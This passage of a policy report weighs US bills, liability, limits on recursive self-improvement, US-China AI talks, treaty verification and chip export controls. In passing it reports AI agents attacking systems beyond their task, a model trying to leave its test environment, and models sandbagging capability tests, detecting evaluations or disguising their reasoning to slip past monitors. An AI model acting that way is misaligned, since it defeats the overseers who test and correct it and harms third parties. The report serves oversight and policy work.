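SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose Northgate's model breaks into a hospital's computers while looking for data. In an ordinary negligence case, the hospital would have to prove that Northgate failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when the company holds the evidence and nobody has settled what reasonable care requires. Under strict liability, the hospital would only have to prove that the model caused the damage.

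One advantage is that the government doesn't have to know which precautions work. If Northgate expects to pay for break-ins, it has a reason to find out for itself. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect its safety measures before selling it a policy. This approach would have suited the Hugging Face attack, in which the victim was identifiable and the damage limited.

But liability is much weaker against the largest risks. If Northgate is worth $50 billion and its model has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. Northgate cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $0.5 billion, and it has a financial reason to spend only a twentieth as much on prevention as the expected harm would justify. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but no insurer could cover human extinction, which would also leave nobody to sue.

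### Limits on the pace of development

SAFE's most unusual provision would let CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limits on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. SAFE would be the first American law to regulate the process that could quickly turn AGI into superintelligence.

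Training compute is the easiest input to limit. CAISI might cap Northgate's next model at 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, twice as many as its last one used. Inspectors could check compliance against the company's chips and electricity records. But an AI doing research might mainly improve training methods rather than increase the number of chips. If Northgate's model found ways to halve the compute needed for a given ability every three months, the company would get sixteen times as much from the same chips after a year. A limit on compute alone would not cover most of that gain.

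A direct limit on capabilities would cover gains from better methods too, but it requires a test that reliably measures capabilities. Developers would have an incentive to do badly on the test, and a model that recognised it might deliberately underperform. The oversight rule would also need a precise standard. If one Northgate researcher has to approve 400 experiments an hour, she has nine seconds for each, so she is formally in charge but can't really check them.

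Amodei has proposed a simpler rule, under which a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. If each generation normally takes six months, a 90-day wait would extend that to nine months and reduce the number of generations in three years from six to four. Evaluators would have time to examine each model before the company used it to develop the next. Anthropic says it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

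California may also give its own regulators the power to cap recursive self-improvement. Governor Newsom released recommendations in November that include this power, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A state cap could cover most leading American developers, but a company might move its research elsewhere.

Opponents will argue that a limit on American companies would let China catch up. This is a fair objection, and it is stronger if the American lead is small. If the United States were six months ahead and each new model had to wait 90 days, two generations would use up the lead if Chinese progress did not depend on American progress. But Chinese developers learn from American research and models, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones somewhat. A flexible rule is easier to defend than a fixed one because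 CAISI could loosen the limit if the lead shrank.

Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that all companies, not only volunteers, should have to accept independent monitors. Such a rule would stop American developers from gaining an advantage over each other by cutting corners, but it would not bind Chinese developers, so it would solve only the domestic part of the race.

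### Banning superintelligence

Casar argues for a ban on the grounds that slowing down does not solve the problem. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, reaching it in 2032 instead of 2029 helps only if people use the extra time to learn how. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that Congress "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Amodei replies that a pause or ban is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that it can be built safely.

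A ban on superintelligence would be hard to write in terms a court could apply. Prosecutors would have to decide whether it covered a model that outdid the best specialists in mathematics and programming but managed a small shop badly, or one that could exceed people only with more computing time. These questions matter especially for a crime with a 20-year sentence, because American courts can strike down criminal laws that do not give people fair notice of what is illegal. Trump has also told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI in general, so Congress would need a definition that clearly excluded ordinary AI such as spam filters.

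The pause is clearer because anyone with access to the records can count operations. But 10<sup>25</sup> operations is a low limit for a rule aimed at superintelligence. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that. The pause would therefore stop companies from training replacements for many ordinary commercial models. Like any fixed compute threshold, it would also stop fewer dangerous systems as methods improved, unless Congress lowered the limit. A higher limit combined with tests of what a model can do would avoid some of these problems, but it would carry a greater risk of missing a dangerous model.

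Prison terms have one advantage over fines, because an executive has to serve a sentence personally, while shareholders ultimately pay a company's fines. But prosecutors need to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, usually after the offence, so the threat of prison works mainly as a deterrent.

### Would the rules protect large companies?

Rules that require expensive audits can help established companies by keeping out new ones. Amuse on X warns that if only a few verifiers qualify, a young company could run out of money while waiting for an appointment. It also cites a Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of the FRONTIER Act. The July text addresses this concern by requiring licensed verifiers only for the largest developers and ordering a yearly review of the verifier market.

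These exemptions protect small companies, but they have the same loophole as the state laws: a developer with no revenue would not need a licensed verifier, however much it spent. It would be better to base the strictest duties on what a model can do and how much compute it used, because a developer's lack of money does not make its model safer. If a small company built a dangerous model, the government could help pay for its tests.

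### The chances of passage

Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Lieu wants his bill to pass before then. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought the whole package could be ready for a vote in December. Trahan is now working on a version that Obernolte has not endorsed, so the new Congress is a more realistic target.

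With at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, Democrats could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate. Trump could then veto the bill. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

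Congress might be able to override a veto by Trump. It did so within days after he vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020. Lau and colleagues report that members are already trying to attach chip export restrictions to this year's defence bill. Sponsors of AI safety rules could try the same in 2027. This would make a veto politically harder, but party leaders might remove the most controversial parts to protect the rest of the bill.

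The politics have moved towards stricter rules. In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for binding government standards, independent evaluations and freedom for states to go further. Two months later, all three regulatory proposals left stronger state laws in place. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called the draft that preceded FRONTIER the best federal framework yet, but harmful overall because it overrode so many state laws. Trahan's revision largely resolves that objection, but it also removes something the White House wants, which makes Trump less likely to sign it.

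MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. But his own accord with the companies says it might make sense to put its steps into law. A compromise could therefore make the promised audits and internal controls legal duties, add incident reporting, and override some state laws. Companies might accept it because they have already promised much of it.

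Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take jurisdiction away from their committees. Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA* reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen compared the Senate to a glacier facing a torrent of AI risks.

A federal law on safety frameworks, incident reporting and audits has perhaps a one in three chance of taking effect before Trump leaves office in January 2029. Mandatory licensing or limits on the pace of development probably have less than a one in ten chance, and a ban on superintelligence has around a one in a hundred chance. These estimates are judgements. A deadly accident involving AI would raise all three, though it would probably help the ban least, because the other measures would still let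 the government and companies use AI for defence.

Even if SAFE passed, its effect would probably depend on the next president. Most of its rules would take effect 18 months after signing, so if it were signed in July 2027, they would start in January 2029, the month Trump leaves office. His successor's Commerce Secretary would then decide which models to block, and CAISI would decide how fast companies could proceed.

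## What countries have agreed, and what a treaty could check

An American law on frontier developers would not bind a laboratory in Beijing or Abu Dhabi, so a lasting limit on AGI would need an agreement between countries. Governments have held summits on advanced AI since 2023 and have repeatedly agreed that it carries serious risks, but none has accepted a binding international limit on how capable its AI may become.

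### Declarations and UN bodies

| Agreement | Who joined | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Open to countries outside Europe too | Binds countries that ratify it |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | None |
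| UN scientific panel and dialogue, 2025 | Open to all UN members | A resolution set them up, but they cannot bind anyone |
| Delhi declaration, 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China | None |
| US-China incident channel and dialogue, 2026 | The two governments | None |

The Bletchley Declaration warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Six months later in Seoul, ministers said a model's ability to evade human oversight could pose a severe risk, and they hoped to propose thresholds for such risks before the next summit. But the Paris statement was mainly about sustainability and access to AI, and it contained no thresholds. The Delhi declaration is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. It has about three times as many backers as Bletchley's, probably because it requires so little of them.

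The Council of Europe's convention on AI is binding and protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit what AI systems can do. It also exempts national defence.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to report on AI every year, and an annual dialogue for governments to discuss AI governance. Neither covers military AI, and the panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The panel could still be useful if both the United States and China came to trust its reports, because in the race game the country that doubts the danger most can start a race that the other would rather avoid.

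China is also building support outside these bodies. It formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026).

### What Washington and Beijing say they agreed

The American and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 (Xu and Yang, *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*, 2024). They did not meet again on the subject for more than two years. In May 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI and trade in New York on 20 September (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). China's commerce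 ministry counts this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. They signed no formal AI agreement, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. Each government published its own description, and the two differ:

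| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Military AI (Shenzhen, November) | No major military operation without a person involved | AI must stay under human control, with no military limits mentioned |

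*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both September texts. *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the White House added that the leaders had agreed to use the term "SI" instead of "AI". However, the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

It is unclear whether the talks promised for November took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* treated that meeting as the promised talks. But UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of a separate dialogue between officials, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described the dialogue as due that month. By 4 December neither government appeared to have announced that the dialogue had happened. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20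 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

Bessent called the understanding on military AI one of the main achievements of the Shenzhen trip, but it appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's summary of the meeting is vaguer than Bessent's account (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A person can be involved in a decision but control very little of it, for example if an officer has ten seconds to approve 200 targets that an AI system has chosen.

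Disputes over other subjects could also disrupt the dialogue. In 2024 the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the talks for the United States, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Treasury now leads the AI talks alongside the trade negotiations, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Sky News Arabia, *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*, 2026). If the truce collapses, the AI talks could stop too.

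### What the incident channel needs

The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, Beijing might take it for an attack, and American officials would need a quick way to explain. Participants in RAND's exercises wanted such a channel in place before a crisis began.

But officials can only report incidents they know about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government first needs rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The United States has only state laws of this kind, and they may not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

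The two governments must also agree on what to report. Triolo thinks unauthorised access to websites in either country is likely to be one trigger for a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would leave out most of the incidents of 2026. A person involved in China's negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, that China wants to settle which events count, how soon each side must report them and what happens if it does not (Wallstreetcn, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). Bessent said he expected something more modest in November, an exchange of best practices for testing models before release and keeping human judgement in command.

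*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends regular meetings with a narrow scope, drawing on the two militaries' talks about encounters at sea. Those talks began in 1998 and have been useful, but they also show that political tension can interrupt such a dialogue. China cancelled them in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until April 2024.

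### Checking a limit, step by step

A promise not to build AGI requires much more trust than a promise to report accidents, because a country that secretly broke the promise not to build it might gain a decisive advantage. If the United States, China and their partners agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, inspectors would have to do five things.

They would first need to find the large chip clusters. Satellites can spot the biggest data centres, which use as much electricity as a city, but smaller clusters could also reach the limit. A chip with a top speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed, performs about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a year. About 8,000 such chips could reach the limit in a year using only around 11 megawatts, which a large factory might use. Tracking chips from the few factories that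 make them, most importantly TSMC's in Taiwan, would be more reliable. Governments could start a register of new chips now, but they would find it harder to trace the millions that companies have already sold.

Developers would then have to declare their training runs, including the chips, dates and planned number of operations. This needs a law but no new technology. The EU already requires companies to notify it of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

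Next, inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips, read their serial numbers and compare the declarations with electricity records. They could do this with existing tools if governments let them in. The fear that inspections would reveal targets was a problem for the Baruch Plan, but it is smaller here because both sides can already see most large data centres from space. The greater fear is that inspectors would steal model weights or military secrets.

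The hardest task is to check what the chips are computing, since the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that the developer keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would repeat a few short stretches of the training to see whether they got the same result.

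Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, the chance that none of them was used for that run is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 percent. This works only if the chips' records are accurate and the country has declared all its chips.

Mauricio Baker, Lennart Heim and colleagues describe six layers of checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Many of these technologies do not yet exist or have not been tested against a determined government. A cruder method, available sooner, is for inspectors to limit the speed of the cables between small groups of chips. This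 would hinder the training of large models, which requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, but each group could still answer customers on its own. However, developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and rewarding good answers. Slow cables would hinder this training less, because much of the work resembles ordinary use.

Finally, inspectors would have to find secret sites. They could look for unexplained electricity use or chip purchases, as intelligence agencies already do. Insiders may be the best source of information. If a secret project employs 200 engineers and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 87 percent. In a police state that vets and watches its engineers, each might have only a 0.1 percent chance, and the project's chance of exposure would fall to 18 percent.

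A treaty could therefore begin with registers, declarations and visits while engineers developed better ways to check computations. Meanwhile, these measures would work well for detecting huge violations but much less well for small ones.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

In November 2025, the technical governance team at Nate Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. They would move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities that inspectors could monitor. People could keep using existing models.

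These numbers are low so that cheating would be slow. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. But if better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, the largest permitted run in five years would achieve as much as a run of 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations does today. The draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer.

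That ban is the treaty's weakest part, because inspectors can count chips but cannot detect ideas. Opponents can argue that honest countries would give up enormous benefits while a country that cheated kept working in secret. MIRI's team would answer that a cheating country with few chips and few researchers would progress slowly, giving others time to find it. They would add that the draft lets members take action against a country that tries to build superintelligence. The team concedes that new methods could weaken the treaty and that governments do not yet have the political will to sign one.

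The United States and China probably have less than a one in twenty chance of agreeing to a binding limit on AGI before 2029. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that red lines and limits on releasing models should wait until smaller steps have restored some trust.

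### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose an alternative that doesn't require a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect any country that tries to dominate the world with AI to face sabotage by its rivals. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate. A rival might start by spying on a project, then secretly corrupt its training, and finally attack its power supply or bomb the data centre. If both sides expect this, neither gains by rushing to build superintelligence. The paper recommends making the threat clearer and building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

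The main objection is that a government may not know when to attack a rival's AI project. A missile launch is obvious, but a company could shift to automated AI research over several months, inside buildings that look the same as before. A government that attacks too early may start a war over an ordinary commercial model, and if it waits too long, the developer may have already copied the finished model to other sites. An attack might also delay the project by only a few months.

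Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never required perfectly clear lines. Nuclear powers do not know exactly what would provoke each other either, and that uncertainty makes them careful. Rivals also do not need to destroy a project permanently if they can keep disrupting it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that countries can already sabotage one another's data centres, so planning for this is safer than ignoring it.

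The reply is reasonable, but deterrence works best against a sudden bid for dominance. It offers less protection if both countries advance at the same speed and one accidentally loses control of its system. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

The treaty and deterrence designs also overlap more than they seem to. A treaty eventually needs some way to punish countries that cheat, and deterrence depends on countries knowing reliably what their rivals are building. Inspections would make both more stable, since a country that can show it is not racing to build AGI gives its rivals less reason to attack.

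### Chip export controls

While these proposals have not been put into practice, the United States already tries to influence who can build AGI by restricting chip exports. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and the rules also cover the machines used to make them. Officials judge a chip mainly by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. The 2023 rules set a limit of 4,800, and Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800.

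But since the Trump administration relaxed its policy in December 2025, the H200 has been the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, according to licensing records released by a House committee chair. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If all of Tencent's chips were H200s, together they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 19 days.

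None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Bessent blames a "paucity" of Chinese orders, which he attributes to China's effort to develop its own chips. If he is right, Beijing's choices did more than American export licensing to keep these chips out of China in 2026.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, shows how hard it is to enforce even a clear rule. Megaspeed allegedly helped supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026.

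The investigators in this case were looking for American products that an American company had sold to a customer in a friendly country. Treaty inspectors would have a harder job, because they would have to find chips that a hostile government was hiding. Unless chip makers keep much better records of where their chips go, a register would miss enough of them to allow a secret training run.

Chinese developers could sometimes rent computing power from data centres abroad instead of smuggling chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close this loophole. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, even though the Commerce Department is responsible for export controls. Bessent had publicly criticised that department for failing to blacklist Megaspeed.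 Remote access is hard to police because a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary or middleman, and the data centre may not know who is using its chips.

Members of Congress want to put stricter controls on chips into the annual defence bill. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. A president could no longer approve a chip like the H200 after lobbying, but also could not offer China chips in return for inspections. Lawmakers have also circulated text from the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to include a way to verify their location. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries support adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

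Location checks work because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

Export controls do nothing to stop an American company from losing control of its own model. They could give the United States enough of a lead to slow down safely, but it would have to choose to use the lead that way. Chinese leaders have good reason to doubt that it would, since American officials describe the controls as a way to stay ahead. Location checks on chips are the part of the policy most useful for a future treaty. China would be more likely to accept them if they also applied to chips in the United States.

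## What experts recommend to regulators

Officials will have to carry out any law or treaty on AGI. To do this, they need to see what developers are doing, test models, require safeguards, stop dangerous systems and revise rules that work badly. Several groups of specialists have rated measures for these tasks since 2023, and companies and research institutes published more detailed plans in 2026. The specialists, companies and institutes agree on many of the measures, but they give little evidence that the measures work and limited detail on who would carry them out.

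### What the surveys found

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) asked 92 specialists whether companies trying to build AGI should adopt each of 50 safety practices. Fifty-one replied, about half of them from the companies themselves. Assessing risks before release, testing models for dangerous capabilities, and letting outsiders audit them each had 98 percent support, and the average practice had 85 percent. The survey described the practices in general terms and did not say when or how companies should adopt them, which made it easy to agree. It also asked what companies should do, not what governments should require of them.

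Respondents rated each practice from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Notifying a government before releasing a powerful model scored 0.9 overall but 0.5 among company staff and 1.5 among academics. The groups were small enough that this gap could be due to chance, but we would expect companies to resist this practice.

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts to judge 27 measures. Only six of the 76 who replied worked in industry. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the most support, with 70 to 91 percent agreeing that it would reduce risk, depending on the kind of risk. But respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw them, none of which a real regulator can take for granted.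 The survey also covered only four kinds of risk, which included biological weapons and discrimination but not loss of control.

| Measure | Rating in 2023 | Agreement in 2024 | EU and US law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | 1.9 | 70–86% | EU; US states leave the method to developers |
| Outside test of a model before release | 1.8 | 62–87% | EU code, in most cases; no US state |
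| Incident reports | 1.7 | 70–91% | EU and California; New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
| Halt when a model proves too dangerous | 1.6 | 51–78% | No automatic halt; the EU can order a withdrawal |
| Registration of large training runs | 1.1 | Not in the top eight | EU |
| Same care for internal use as for release | 1.0 | Not asked | California, in part; New York from January 2027 |

Legislators have since adopted much of what these experts wanted, so the surveys are now more useful for finding gaps in the law than for finding new ideas. The last row is the most outdated. Respondents in 2023 were lukewarm about treating internal use as carefully as release, but the best-known breaches of 2026 happened during companies' own tests. Regulators should give internal use a higher priority than the respondents did.

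The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) describes a broader consultation from late 2023, which included lawyers, diplomats and ethicists as well as AI specialists. In all, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and about two-thirds of them answered at least one question. Seventy percent of respondents gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to having both human and automatic ways to turn off an AGI that breaks its rules, while only 39 percent rated national licensing that highly. They did not agree on a world authority. Forty-seven percent thought a system led by a UN agency would be effective, and 45 percent said the same of the nearly opposite idea, AGI that nobody owns. Regulators could not act on some of the resulting recommendations, such as giving an AGI a "compassionate capability", because no inspector would know how to check for one.

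*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European experts in mid-2024. They broadly agreed that a law's ability to keep up with AI depends more on how officials implement and enforce it than on its scope or technical detail. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts, who placed most of the responsibility on frontier developers and the bodies that govern them. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. However, a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that, so the 85 percent figure is weak evidence about the chance of losing control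 of AI.

Hardly any of the respondents had enforced safety rules for a living, and only five policymakers answered in each round of the European study. Schuett and colleagues suggest that future surveys include people from aviation and nuclear power. A bank examiner probably knows more than most AI researchers about how companies evade rules.

### Seeing danger early

Governments have often learned of AI incidents late, and from the company responsible. The remedy experts favour most is to require developers to report incidents, including near misses, in which something went wrong but caused no harm. For example, a developer would report that an AI agent had tried and failed to leave its test environment. Experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues pointed to aviation. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence and with some protection from penalties,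 so the authorities hear about dangerous situations before a plane crashes. The aviation system is the best evidence for the measure, although a pilot has less to lose by reporting a mistake than a company whose share price depends on its next model.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law from June 2026, also recommends incident reporting, but only for incidents "involving deployed models". That wording might exclude the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out a month later during an internal test. The blueprint is better on recursive self-improvement, since it would have outside assessors regularly check how much of a company's AI research its models are doing and how the company uses its most capable models in-house.

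Few countries are ready to receive such reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that at most seven of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The conference is a Chinese-led organisation, and the paper's contributors include Western researchers as well as staff of Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Chinese and Western experts therefore see the same gap, which may help the American and Chinese governments agree on what to report to each other.

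Regulators need analysts for this task more than they need a large agency. If five developers each filed 20 reports a month and each report took an analyst a day to check, five analysts could do the work. They would need the right to ask for an AI agent's logs, because a company's summary may leave out the most embarrassing part. One expert warned that the reports could overwhelm a regulator, so the analysts would also need a way to sort them by urgency.

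### Testing models

A developer that tests its own model has a commercial reason to interpret a worrying result generously. Outside tests address this, but only if the testers have good access. Shrivastava's *Speed to safety* reports a warning from Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, that frontier models can deceive people, including by detecting when someone is evaluating them. Testers therefore need to compare a model's behaviour in tests with logs of its ordinary work inside the company. They also need versions of the model without the usual filters, which the British institute had when it found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task.

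When developers give governments access to their models voluntarily, they can also withhold it. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British institute before release, the first time this had happened with a major model. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but the institute had no power to require the submission. A parliamentary committee has since recommended giving the institute a basis in law.

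OpenAI's blueprint would make testing by CAISI compulsory for the most capable models once the agency had enough expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and the company would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. This would protect companies from a slow agency, but it would also let a government that opposes testing end it by understaffing CAISI. Congress could reduce that risk by letting CAISI extend the deadline once if it had already found a serious problem.

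Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, wants AI developers to fund a body that tests their models. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, he would model it on Finra, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass the tests before they could be sold in the United States. With industry money, the body could pay salaries that a government agency cannot, but the government would need to make the fees compulsory. Most of the board would be independent.

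Regulators would need fairly few testers. Suppose five developers each release a major model every two months, and six specialists spend four weeks testing each one. That is 720 weeks of work a year, or about 16 full-time jobs. Also testing models that developers use internally might double or triple the number. Recruiting the testers is harder. OpenAI recommends letting CAISI hire quickly and pay more, as the Commerce Department could when it set up its programme to subsidise chip factories, and bringing in company researchers for short periods. These researchers would bring current knowledge, but there would need to be rules against conflicts of interest.

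The Federation of American Scientists says existing government-funded centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, could check the NSA's assessments of AI models. Using these centres is probably the fastest way to expand American testing, because it requires no new institution or law.

### Requiring safeguards

Tests can reveal the problems a model has when it is tested, but regulators also want companies to run themselves in ways that prevent problems and catch the ones tests miss. Between 59 and 79 percent of the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues thought risk would fall if companies had board risk committees, chief risk officers and rules requiring more than one person to approve dangerous steps. These measures address a common problem, in which the people responsible for meeting a launch date also decide whether the product is safe.

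Bengio and colleagues set out options for governments without recommending particular laws. They emphasise layers of safeguards, because no single safeguard is reliable. If three independent safeguards each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions, all three together miss only 0.1 percent. But if all three rely on reading a model's written reasoning, a model that disguises its reasoning might get past all of them, and the three together would miss nearly as much as one alone. A regulator should therefore ask how many safeguards a company has and what could make them all fail at once.

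Independent audits are the usual way to check that safeguards exist. The experts supported them but warned that auditors lack standard methods and may not be independent. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies, because the companies paying for audits had too much influence over the auditors. A regulator of AI audits could likewise repeat a sample of each auditor's work. A small team could thoroughly repeat two or three audits a year if it had the same access to models and records as the original auditors.

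In September 2026, 22 political leaders called for compulsory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with enough access to assess risks, and common international standards. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada and the European Commission, but not those of the United States, China or Britain, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Those three governments have the most direct control over leading developers.

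### Stopping a dangerous system

Developers paused work several times in 2026, but they chose when to stop and resume. Experts want someone else to make at least part of that decision. Under one measure in the 2024 survey, a company would have to halt immediately if a model crossed limits set by a regulator or standards body. Support ranged from 51 to 78 percent, lower than for incident reporting. Many people who favour such limits in principle may doubt that anyone knows where to set them.

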